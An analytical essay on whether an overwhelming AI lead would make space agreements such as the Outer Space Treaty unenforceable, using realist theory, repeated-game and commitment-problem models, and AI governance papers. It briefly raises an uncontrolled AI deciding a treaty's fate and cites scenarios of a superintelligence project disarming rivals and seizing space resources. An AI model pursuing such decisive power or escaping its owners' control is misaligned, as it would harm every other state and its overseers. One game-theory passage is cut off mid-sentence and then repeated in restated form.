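# The realist case that overwhelming AI power would void earlier space agreements

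## The question and the agreements at stake

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international agreement limiting what states may claim beyond Earth, bars them from appropriating the Moon, another planet or any other part of outer space. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) doubt that such rules would still matter much if a single actor came to overpower everyone else. Their doubt fits realism, a family of international relations theories in which states, with no authority above them, act on power and interest and keep agreements only as long as those favor doing so.

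Suppose that five spacefaring powers agree that each may take up to a fifth of the solar system's reachable ice, metal and sunlight. They sign because none of them knows which will lead in AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives this reasoning for a bargain between the United States and China: a guarantee of 20% of power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The expected share is the same either way, so the preference depends on the first fifth being worth more than any later fifth, which is plausible for a state that wants above all to survive.

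Then one of the five builds AI systems that outperform its own scientists, engineers and officers, and within a few years its industry and weapons outclass those of the other four together. The leader no longer needs insurance against losing, and it is now choosing between a fifth and the whole. According to the paper, a winner would then have no incentive to share power. That is a little too quick, since the leader may have had other reasons to sign, or may have other reasons to comply. Other states might still be able to hurt it, it might expect to need them later, its own officials might resist breaking the agreement, or it might not want the rest. The question is whether any of these reasons would make it comply.

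### Three things "void" can mean

Calling the five-power agreement void now could mean three things. The agreement could be void in law, so that the leader has no obligation under it and can claim half the asteroid belt without breaching it. It could be unenforceable, so that the claim is a breach but nobody can make the leader stop or pay. Or it could be idle, meaning that the leader behaves exactly as it would if nobody had signed.

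Realists claim that the agreement would be unenforceable and, in the strong form of their view, would have no effect. They can accept that it is still law. Treaty law has a narrow doctrine that lets a party invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but the realist argument is separate from it.

Showing that an agreement is idle is harder than it looks, because it requires knowing what the leader would have done without the agreement. Whether the leader complied does not settle this. A leader that has no use for Mars complies with a ban on claiming it, but the ban is idle because the leader would have left Mars alone anyway. Suppose instead that a leader promised to stop at a fifth of the asteroid belt, wanted nine tenths, and settled for four tenths because its lawyers and allies resisted. It broke its promise, but the promise still kept it from taking another half of the belt. The strong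 claim therefore needs the premise that only outside enforcement was holding the leader to its word, which the claim of unenforceability does not need.

### How large a lead

The leader in these scenarios may be a state, a bloc, a company or a small group. The size of its lead matters, and a sufficient lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) traces the phrase to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure rivals about its AI, uses a stricter definition from forthcoming work by Coates. Under that definition, the leader must have "the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all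 levers of power" and be able to sustain that position indefinitely.

The added condition about time matters a good deal for treaties. A state that could conquer the world this year, but whose rivals would catch up within ten years if it held back, may meet Bostrom's definition but not the stricter one. Such a state still has to deal with others later, so it has a reason to care whether they trust its promises. Only a lead that lasts indefinitely would remove that reason entirely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival views, describes the expectation that beyond a certain point a leader could maintain its lead indefinitely or even widen it.

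Definitions also differ over whether the leader must be willing to use its advantage. Pimpale notes that Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale includes "plausible political will" in his own working definition because, he argues, a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. That may suit a study of weapons, but Bostrom's separation is better for the question about treaties. Whether the leader would use its power against an agreement is the question in dispute, and a definition should not settle it in advance.

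An actor can be far ahead in AI and still lack a decisive advantage, because the advantage has to hold against its nearest rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) illustrates this with numbered levels of capability. AI at some very high level might let its owner defeat anyone who had only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over a rival one level behind. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lesser lead that is still large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He has AI systems themselves in mind, but a state could also be able to do terrible damage without being able to rule.

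The early Cold War is a test case for the definitions. According to Pimpale, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely number of dead. It is unclear whether the United States could have dominated the world had it tried. Readers debated this in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter. One thought that the American bomb might have met the definition. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The second reader admitted that no experiment could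 settle the question. A state may therefore be far stronger than its rivals without its advantage being clearly "decisive", and Patell and Guest are likewise unsure that AI could ever confer such an advantage.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967, and it entered into force that October. It now has 118 parties. According to the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, the treaty's principles say that all states are free to explore and use outer space, but must do so for the benefit of all countries. No state may appropriate any of it, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". States also may not put nuclear arms, or any other weapon of mass destruction, into orbit or on the Moon or a planet.

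Free use and the ban on appropriation are in tension. A state may land and work on the Moon but may not appropriate any of it, yet long use of a good site can exclude others as effectively as a formal claim. States and lawyers dispute what counts as "appropriation", especially in mining. The treaty does not allot shares to states, so the five-power bargain in the example is more demanding than anything in force among the major space powers. The nearest attempt was the 1979 Moon Agreement, which set fairly strict rules on natural resources, but the biggest space powers stayed out of it, according to *Space governance*, a profile of the field by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Future agreements are also at stake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one under which nobody would send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or without wide approval.

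Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. If a company rather than a government held the lead in AI, its home state would still be responsible for what the company did on the Moon. This assumes the state is strong enough to supervise the company. No American space company is close to overpowering the US government, yet Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that the United States, the source of more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025, is already yielding to commercial operators on this duty.

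A state that believes another has broken the treaty can protest and ask for consultations, but it cannot force the other into court. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states only with their consent, and the treaty has no clause giving that consent in advance. A party may also withdraw on one year's notice. Barentine and Venkatesan conclude that the treaty has no "real enforcement teeth" and no way to resolve disputes definitively, and that its success so far rests on norms the parties have pledged to follow. They compare it to the League of Nations but still consider it the best option available. The treaty's text supports them on the lack of a court, though they are astronomers and disclaim expertise in war or international relations.

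If nobody has ever been able to enforce the treaty in court, an overwhelming lead in AI cannot take that power away, which complicates the realist claim somewhat. But the lead could take away the looser pressure that has served in place of a court. Other states might no longer be able to answer a breach with breaches of their own, withhold cooperation or, as a last resort, use force.

### What the leader would stand to gain

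Sunlight gives the clearest measure of the resources in question. The Sun shines in all directions, so at Earth's distance its light has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million kilometres. Earth, with a radius of about 6,371 kilometres, blocks a disc of that light. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere. With R for Earth's radius and d for its distance from the Sun,

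πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. 80,000 Hours puts the share at less than a billionth, which is right. The figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, around two-billionths, is roughly four times too high, though nothing in the paper's argument depends on the difference.

The same paper estimates that humanity's energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A leader that placed collectors around the Sun and caught one millionth of its output would therefore receive some 2,200 times as much sunlight as the whole Earth does, or about 22 million times the energy that people now produce. According to the paper, a country could come to dominate the others in this way without military action, and even without making them poorer in absolute terms. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on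 the Effective Altruism Forum, went further, claiming that the first actor to begin a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of a decisive strategic advantage, unless AI had already decided the matter. The comment includes no calculation, but the view is understandable given that the Sun's output is 2.2 billion times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

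The same ratio also gives some reason to expect a leader to keep its word. A fifth of the Sun's output is about 440 million times what falls on Earth. A leader with ordinary wants, such as security and a comfortable population, could satisfy them many times over within its treaty share and might not think the other four fifths worth a conflict. But a leader that wanted as much as possible, or wanted its rivals to have nothing, would still have a reason to take the rest.

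### Where the question arose

The worry that AI might make space law obsolete appears in a September 2022 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* (Ezell, Chang and Willner, 2022) introduced a new group to study long-term space governance. One reader welcomed the announcement but doubted that space governance could become truly important before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Carson Ezell, one of the group's directors, largely conceded the point, and thought it highly probable that specific rules for space that states adopted before AGI "might not be very important", especially in the worst cases.

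He had several reservations. He thought early rules might affect society and the balance of power in the years before AGI. He expected some parts of the framework to survive AGI's arrival, and thought space could be a place to test forms of governance that AI would later need. He also expected the values of the leading space actors to become very important. The forum comment is short and hedged twice, and it doesn't explain how the rules would lose their force. It matters because it comes from someone with good reason to defend the value of early space rules.

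80,000 Hours makes a similar point, that later decisions may override whatever people agree now, and calls this washout. It considers washout especially likely with transformative AI, which would change the political order and quickly bring new space technologies. Washout is a broader idea than the realist claim. If all five powers in the example met again after AGI arrived and willingly replaced their agreement with a better one, the old agreement would have washed out without anyone being wronged. The realist has in mind a case where four of the five still want the agreement and the fifth disregards it.

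*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that early agreements could still help, because other countries would be more likely to intervene against an exclusive grab for off-world resources if it clearly violated international law. They would have to act before the leader became too powerful to stop, and the rule would have to be clear enough for them to recognise a breach. The 1967 treaty is probably not clear enough, because its parties cannot agree on what appropriation covers.

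## The realist view of treaties

Even a clear ban on taking resources from space would protect nobody unless something made the strongest state obey it. Realists trace their doubts about this to Athens, some 2,400 years ago.

### Athens, Hobbes and Spinoza

Accounts of the realist view usually start with the Melian Dialogue in Thucydides' *The History of the Peloponnesian War*. In the sixteenth year of its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 troops, by Thucydides' figures, against Melos, a small island that Spartans had settled and that refused to join the Athenian empire. The Athenian envoys asked the Melians to leave justice out of the discussion, because right "is only in question between equals in power". In another translation, which makes the reasoning clearer, the standard of justice depends on "the equality of power to compel". Two equals can each punish the other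 for a wrong, so both have a reason to argue about what is fair, but Melos had no way to punish Athens.

The envoys' reasoning would also cover an agreement between equals, one of whom later became much stronger, although the quarrel with Melos was not over a treaty. Thucydides does not say that he shares this reasoning, and he also records the Melians' answer, which appeals to Athenian interests. They urge Athens not to destroy "our common protection", the custom that lets anyone in danger appeal to what is fair, because Athens might need it one day and its enemies would take a terrible revenge if it fell. Athens took the island anyway, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Twelve years later it lost the war. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city and Sparta refused, so the Melians were right that Athens could fall but only partly right about what would follow.

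In *Of Common-Wealth* (1651), the second part of his *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes argues that people reliably keep their promises to each other only under a power that can punish them: "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". He was writing mainly about individuals, but he extends the argument to cities and kingdoms, which try to weaken their neighbours for their own security. In an earlier chapter he goes further and claims that where there is no common power there is no law, and therefore no injustice. On that view, an agreement between states would be void in law as well as unenforceable.

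Hobbes thought that people without a ruler follow the laws of nature, including the one that requires them to keep covenants, when they are willing and can do so safely. A weak state that keeps its word may be ruined if the other side cheats, but a state that nobody can hurt runs little risk, so it cannot use danger as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Whether it keeps the treaty then depends on its will, and Hobbes expected little of that, since he thought that our natural passions carry us to partiality, pride and revenge unless we fear punishment.

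Spinoza's *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, comes closest to the claim that power would void a treaty. Spinoza starts from the premise that a state has as much right as it has power, and that two states relate to each other as two people would without a government. One state is under another's control to the extent that it fears the other, is stopped by it from doing what it wants, or needs its help to survive or grow. An alliance therefore lasts as long as fear of loss or hope of gain moves both sides, and either side may leave once it loses that motive.

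Spinoza denies that leaving a treaty is treachery. He argues that both sides joined on the same terms, and both knew that whichever first became free of fear would be its own master. In his view, the abandoned ally can blame only its own foolishness for entrusting its safety to a state whose supreme law is its own well-being.

This argument is hard to apply to the five-power agreement in the earlier example, which the parties signed as insurance against losing. If they all understood that the winner could leave after winning, the agreement never protected the losers. Either the five were as foolish as Spinoza suggests, or they expected something besides fear to hold the winner to the agreement. Modern law also gives the winner less freedom to leave than Spinoza does. The doctrine of changed circumstances generally covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and these five signed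 because they foresaw that one of them might pull ahead.

Spinoza's own account also leaves room for a treaty to survive one state's military supremacy, because he names hope of profit alongside fear of loss as a reason to keep a treaty. A state that no longer feared anyone might still need its neighbours' trade or skills, which would give it a reason to stay in the alliance.

### Modern realists

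Carr's *The Sanctity of Treaties* (2016), a chapter from a reissue of his 1939 book *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, begins with the principle that states must keep their treaties. Carr considers this principle essential to any international community and notes that all states recognise it in theory. Treaties also matter more between states than contracts do within a state, because they contain states' only written obligations.

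Carr questioned what supports the principle that treaties must be kept when no court or police force can compel a state to obey. He argued that the obligation to obey any law must rest on something outside the law, in practice the politics of a community that accepts it, and the community of states is weak. A treaty's terms also stay fixed while the balance of power among its parties changes. The states that benefited from it then insist that treaties are sacred, while those that have outgrown it demand a revision.

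Hans Morgenthau, perhaps the most influential realist of the mid-twentieth century, shared Carr's view that legal rules between states are precarious. Yet in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he also held that states observe most rules of international law most of the time, usually without being forced to, because most of the rules suit all the states concerned. Power decides the smaller number of cases in which compliance would affect states' relative strength. On this view the duty to help stranded astronauts is fairly safe, since honouring it weakens no state, but a treaty that divided the Sun's output into fifths would be much less safe.

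Mearsheimer (1994) gives the boldest statement of the realist view in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. He defines an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, a definition that includes treaties. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state can do others some harm, and that none can be certain what the others intend. He also assumes that states want above all to survive and that they think strategically about how to survive. He infers from these five assumptions that states will fear each other, look after themselves, and try to become as strong as possible relative to other states.

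Such states can still cooperate, but they worry about cheating and about who gains more. Suppose a mining treaty would earn one state $10 billion and its rival $30 billion. Both would be richer, but the first state may refuse to sign because the rival could spend the extra $20 billion on weapons. Mearsheimer thinks states can make a deal when its terms roughly match the distribution of power and ease the worry about cheating, and he cites the Cold War arms control agreements as an example. If he is right, a large shift in power would remove much of the reason states accepted the original terms.

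Mearsheimer concludes that institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior" and matter only at the margins. He uses the American-led North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) as his example. He credits peace in Cold War Europe to the balance of power rather than to NATO itself, and reports the realist expectation that NATO would have to disappear or reconstitute itself once the Soviet Union was gone. NATO has since grown from 16 members to 32. Realists can call this growth a reconstitution on American terms, but a forecast that allows for both the alliance's end and its renewal rules out little.

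Critics replied within months. Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major states would invest in expanding institutions that had no significance. According to them, Mearsheimer's answer was that American policymakers were ideologically blind to realism. Ruggie (1995) accepted that the United States pursued its interests after the Second World War, but argued that its policymakers also had institutional aims, which they showed in their approach to the United Nations, NATO and European unification. Mearsheimer could give a better answer, since he also holds that the most powerful states shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power. But an institution that helps a state keep its power must have some effect on what other states do. The claim that institutions have no independent effect is therefore too strong, though they may do little to restrain the states that designed them.

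Mearsheimer's theory is also difficult to apply to a state that has already won. He writes that a state's ideal outcome is to become the hegemon, the dominant power in the system, because its survival would then be "almost guaranteed". This explains why a state would seek dominance, but it explains much less about what the state would do afterwards, because fear drove the competition and the hegemon has little left to fear. Realists disagree about what motivates states. As Mearsheimer notes, Morgenthau believed that states have a will to power, while Kenneth Waltz, the other leading realist of the period, assumed only that they want to survive. A hegemon with a will to power would keep taking more, but one that wanted only to survive might leave a treaty alone if its share already kept it safe, unless it worried about some future rival.

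In *Sovereignty* (1999), Stephen Krasner uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for a pattern in which rulers keep endorsing a principle but violate it when it gets in their way. A principle can last for centuries like this, and treaties can likewise survive on paper while powerful states ignore them. A dominant power might therefore never withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty, and the other parties could infer little from its continued membership about what it was doing on the Moon.

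### Four explanations of compliance

Realists have to explain why states appear to comply with so much international law if the law itself has so little effect on their behavior. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, give four explanations in *The Limits of International Law* (2005): coincidence of interest, coordination, cooperation and coercion. One party's dominance would affect each of the four differently.

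Coincidence of interest means that a state does what a treaty requires because it wants to anyway. Most parties to the Outer Space Treaty keep nuclear weapons out of orbit because they have no nuclear weapons. Dominance need not end this kind of compliance, but the treaty isn't what causes it. The coincidence may also end when a state gains new abilities. A government that cannot mine asteroids loses nothing by leaving them alone, but it may reconsider once it can.

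In coordination problems, states care more about acting in step than about which arrangement they settle on. If two satellite operators use the same radio frequency in the same region, each can ruin the other's signal. Both gain from dividing the frequencies, and once they have done so, neither gains by ignoring the division. A dominant state would still want its signals to get through, so this kind of agreement could well survive. However, the dominant state could insist on the division that suited it best, and it would lose interest in the agreement if it could make its signals immune to interference from others. Coordination is thus the best prospect for a treaty that affects what states do, but it is better suited to frequencies and traffic rules than to deciding who gets the ice.

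Cooperation is the explanation that dominance damages most. Here each state would gain by cheating today and holds back because the others would respond in kind. Game theorists model this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let a state receive R in each year that everyone keeps the agreement, T in the year that it cheats, and P in every later year, when the others have stopped cooperating with it for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

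If treaty compliance is modeled as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one violation permanently ends cooperation, a state does at least as well by complying as by defecting when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). Here R is a state's payoff per period when both sides comply, T is its payoff from defecting while the other complies, P is its payoff when both defect, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period's payoff relative to the current one.

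With payoffs of T = 5 for breaking the agreement while others comply, R = 3 while everyone complies and P = 1 after the agreement collapses, the state will keep its word as long as it values next year at least half as much as this year. If it becomes so strong that the others' retaliation barely hurts it, and P rises to 2.8, it will comply only if it values next year at least about 91% as much as this year. If P rises above 3, the state does better after the collapse than under the agreement, and it will not comply however much it values the future. The shadow of the future, meaning the influence of expected later dealings on a present choice, therefore restrains a state only if breaking the agreement can leave it worse off later.

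A dominant state can force weaker states to observe a treaty they would rather break, but no other state can force it to comply. In Hobbes's terms, it holds the only sword. It could confine the other four powers to their fifths of the solar system while taking whatever it liked from those fifths. The agreement would then still have a large effect on the other powers, but it would not restrain the dominant state, where restraint is most needed.

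Goldsmith and Posner deliberately exclude the possibility that states comply because they, or their officials, prefer to obey international law. This makes their theory cleaner, since assuming this preference could explain any instance of compliance. But their four explanations therefore cannot show that the preference doesn't exist. Evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as statistical studies of how states behave after they join treaties.

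### What realists do not claim

Realists do not claim that states break treaties whenever they can. Morgenthau acknowledged that states routinely observe them, and Mearsheimer writes that states frequently cooperate, even with rivals. Realists also need not approve of what they describe. *The Canon*, a short Times Higher Education essay on Carr's book, stresses that he went far beyond crude realism and wanted respect for justice as well as power. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow similarly reads Morgenthau as starting his analysis with power but holding that a successful foreign policy had to be tempered by ethical considerations. Lebow also attributes to him the view that theory cannot predict international affairs. A realist who held that view would hesitate to say what any particular hegemon would do with any particular treaty.

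Many realists also advise powerful states to hold back. Morgenthau opposed the Vietnam War and Mearsheimer opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, each largely because he thought the war would not serve American interests. Realists usually argue that a state that overreaches exhausts itself and frightens others into combining against it. This argument loses some of its force as those risks shrink, but not all of it, because a state can misjudge its own strength. Mearsheimer accepts that states miscalculate, partly because their adversaries have reasons to hide how strong or weak they are. A leading state that believed nobody could hurt it might discover its mistake only after breaking the treaty.

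### Political leaders in January 2026

On 7 January 2026, days after American special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, US President Donald Trump gave an interview to the New York Times, which was republished in The Irish Times' *‘I don’t need international law’* (2026). Asked whether anything limited his global powers, he said, "My own morality. My own mind." According to IANS's *Trump says only his ‘morality’ limits his power*, the transcript released that Sunday shows he added "and that's very good". When reporters pressed him on whether his administration had to abide by international law, he answered "I do", then said it depended on the definition.

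Trump's answer is only partly a realist one. Realists would agree that law alone does not stop a great power, but they would expect other states' power to do so and would put little trust in a leader's morality. His comments on Greenland are more relevant to space. A 1951 treaty already allows the United States to reopen military bases there, but he wanted ownership, which he said provides things "you can't get from just signing a document". The Outer Space Treaty similarly lets states use space freely but not own any of it. A government that valued ownership for its own sake would find that unsatisfying even if it had all the access it needed. Still, Trump did not reject agreements altogether. He was relaxed about the coming expiry of the last major nuclear arms control agreement with Russia, but said he would make a better one.

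A week after the interview, *President Trump may disregard international law* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, argued that states without superpower status see adherence to international law as the foundation of stable relations rather than as idealism. It appeared with a photograph, taken two days earlier, of the Gambian justice minister at the International Court of Justice. Small states were evidently still using the law, but this is little evidence about whether the largest ones felt bound by it.

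Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, accepted much of the realist description in *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum on 20 January (Carney, 2026). He repeated Thucydides' line about the strong and the weak but objected that people present it as inevitable. He said countries like his had always known that the story of a rules-based order was "partially false" and that the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient. They had gone along with it because it was useful, which is close to what Krasner describes.

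Unlike the Athenian envoys, Carney argued that middle powers could still make rules and legitimacy count if they acted together. He warned that a hegemon cannot exploit its relationships forever, because its allies will look for other partners. Like the Melians, he was appealing to the strong state's interests. His warning has force only while the hegemon needs what its allies provide, and he conceded that great powers can "for now" go it alone. A state that could replace its allies' minerals, markets and soldiers with the output of its own machines could go it alone for much longer.

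## Why an overwhelming AI lead would remove outside enforcement

Carney was warning hegemons that they could lose their partners. On the realist view, only threats of this sort make strong states keep agreements, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other states can hold the leader to a treaty only by making a breach costly. They can retaliate, stop cooperating with it or stop trusting its promises.
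2. A decisive strategic advantage would shrink those costs until they were smaller than the leader's gain from a breach.
3. Nothing the leader did before winning could put back a cost large enough to stop it.
4. Therefore, after winning, the leader would keep a space agreement only if it had reasons of its own for keeping it.

In the terms used earlier, this would make the agreement unenforceable but not necessarily idle.

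Premise 1 is fairly safe because it concerns only outside pressure. It also covers rewards for compliance, because a state that breaks its word loses the reward, so the reward counts as cooperation that others could withdraw. The other two premises are harder to defend.

### What a decisive lead would do to the penalties

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists what the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might quickly be able to do. It could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It could also seize control of space resources and keep others away from them. The note, which was published as unfinished work, calls this speculative. How much of it comes true would depend on how fast, sustained and concentrated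 any "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) was.

If the list is right, each penalty in premise 1 would become much weaker. Disarmed states could not retaliate by force. Sanctions and a reputation for cheating would matter little to a leader whose machines could make nearly everything it wanted.

Penalties would also shrink relative to the leader's wealth. If the other four powers in the five-power example could cost the leader $300 billion a year, that would be 1% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one today. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same loss would be 0.01%. In what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, penalties and signals that matter under today's balance of power may matter very little once one side has overwhelming power.

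The strength of premise 2 depends on how one defines a decisive strategic advantage. On Coates's stricter definition, the premise is close to a tautology, because a state that can always get its way can also get away with breaking a treaty. On Bostrom's definition, the premise could be false. A state might be able to conquer the world but lose ten of its own cities in the process, and a threat to those cities might still deter it from taking the asteroids. Anyone who uses the strict definition can therefore defend premise 2 easily, but must then show that such an advantage is possible.

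Many people think AI couldn't give anyone overwhelming power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much human work without producing weapons that let one actor prevail over all others. People who hold this view will reject premise 2. Those who hold the rival "dominance doctrine" accept it, but they also assume that the leader can control its AI. If the leader can't, the AI's preferences would decide what happened to the treaty.

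Even if an overwhelming lead is possible, other countries would have some leverage while it was forming. William MacAskill, a philosopher, points out in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Chip factories and the machines inside them take a long time to build, so these countries would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's note on world government, other countries could gain access to the leading AI models by threatening war or withholding components. Such threats would work by preventing the decisive lead. Once the leader had its own factories, they could not punish a later breach of a space agreement. They would also fail against a coalition that already included the chip-making countries.

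### A deal worth signing and worth breaking

In the five-power example, each state started with about a one-in-five chance of winning. MacAskill considers a bargain from the perspective of a likely winner, the United States. It would promise to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty, and in return China would let it go through the most dangerous stretch of AI development alone. He argues that the promise would serve American interests, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

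He gives no formula, but a simple one shows why the deal is attractive and how it could fail. If the value of a share is its square root, the first slices of the pie are worth more than the later ones. The whole pie is then worth 1, four fifths of it is worth 0.894, and one fifth is worth 0.447.

| | Value of keeping the deal | Value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Likely winner, before the race | 0.894 | 0.8 (80% chance of everything) |
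| Other side, before the race | 0.447 | 0.2 (20% chance of everything) |
| Winner, after the race | 0.894 | 1 (break the deal and take everything) |

Before the outcome is known, both sides prefer the deal to the gamble. Once one side has won, it prefers to break the deal unless it would lose more than 0.106 by doing so, the difference between 1 and 0.894. As in the five-power case, the winner wants to break the deal because it no longer needs the insurance, not because either side's tastes have changed or either has learned that it misjudged the other.

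The other side can foresee this risk but might sign anyway. If a betrayal would leave it with nothing, signing is worth 0.447 times the chance that the winner keeps its word, and refusing is worth 0.2. It should therefore sign unless it thinks the chance of betrayal is above about 55%. Because a side can have good reason to accept a promise it doubts, the existence of an agreement is poor evidence that its parties expect it to hold.

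The winner's temptation to break the deal also depends on how much it values the fifth it would give up by keeping it. If the value of a share is its fourth root, keeping the deal is worth 0.946 and the temptation is 0.054. With the tenth root, the temptation is 0.022. If value equals the share, the temptation is 0.2, but such a state would have gained nothing from signing as insurance. The states that gain most from signing as insurance therefore gain least from breaking the deal, provided their tastes stay the same. This is somewhat reassuring, although a state that always meant to break the deal would be more eager to sign than any of them.

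### Powell's commitment problem

Complete openness between the two sides might not rescue such a deal, as Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The paper starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all, given that war destroys things they could have shared. Many theorists had blamed poor information, which can lead a state to misjudge its enemy's strength or resolve and offer too little to avoid war. Powell assumes that both sides know everything relevant and finds that bargaining can still break down.

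Suppose a declining state and a rising state share a pie of size 1 every year. They can divide it by agreement, or either can start a war that settles the division permanently and destroys a fifth of every year's pie. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but a 90% chance from next year on.

If the declining state attacks now, it has a 0.7 probability of winning and keeping the 0.8 of the pie that the war leaves, for an average of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.28. The rising state can offer at most the whole pie this year. The declining state must therefore choose between 0.56 every year and, at best, 1 this year followed by 0.28 every year after. It will attack if it values next year more than about 61% as much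 as this year.

Both states would do better with a lasting peace in which the declining state got 0.6 and the rising state 0.4, since war now would give them only 0.56 and 0.24 on average. The rising state would gladly promise this today, but next year it could get 0.72 by fighting, and no court could make it settle for 0.4. Powell writes that after a sufficiently large and rapid shift in power, the formerly weak state is "certain to want to renege".

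In general, the bargain fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting in year t, B is the present value of all the pies to come, and δ is again the weight given to next year. The left side measures how fast the rising state is gaining power, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. For very patient states in the simple case, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.6 and d is 0.2, so 0.48 > 0.2 and the states fight.

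Powell's simple case assumes that a war next year would be as destructive as a war today. Under that assumption, the condition can never hold if war destroys half or more of the pie, since Δ cannot exceed 1. That would seem to rule out a preventive war between nuclear powers. A decisive strategic advantage would break the assumption, because a later war would do little damage to the leader. If the leader could soon win with certainty and without losses, it would have no reason to leave its rival anything. The rival, if patient enough, would then prefer even a ruinous war now. Suppose a war today would destroy nine tenths of the pie and the rival had a 70% chance of winning it. The rival could expect 0.07 of the pie a year from fighting and, after this year, nothing from waiting.

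Powell assumes that states care only about their shares and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Under those assumptions, inspections and frank talks cannot save an agreement when power shifts far and fast enough. His result does not prove that treaties have no force of their own, because it assumes this from the start.

Weaker states may not attack a rival that is gaining an overwhelming lead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have historically gone to preventive war when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but it adds that policymakers with no experience of such powerful AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They might risk an attack if they could see that the rival's best systems were rapidly improving themselves. The other parties to a space agreement may therefore notice the danger only when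 they can no longer do much about it.

An attack might not solve the problem either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account never explains how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. A raid that destroyed the leader's data centres but left its engineers alive would delay the leader by a few years, but once it had rebuilt, its promises would be as hard to believe as before.

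A slower shift in power leaves a better chance of a peaceful bargain. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) argue that new alliances rarely provoke preventive wars, even though they can shift power a good deal, because the allies can offer their common enemy concessions. They add that limits on an alliance's strength or on the speed of its implementation make such bargains possible. Powell's condition gives the same result. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 0.3 to 0.9 in three yearly steps of 0.2, each step would give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 that war destroys, so the condition for war would never hold.

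A slow shift in power would be more likely to preserve peace than to preserve the treaty. In the model, the declining state avoids war by conceding more each year as its position weakens, so its share still ends up near 0.28. Similarly, the four followers in the five-power agreement might never be attacked but still lose most of their fifths through repeated renegotiation. Giving up space resources could speed this up, because they are themselves a source of power. Powell discusses the same difficulty with the Golan Heights in 1967, where giving up ground would also have meant giving up military strength.

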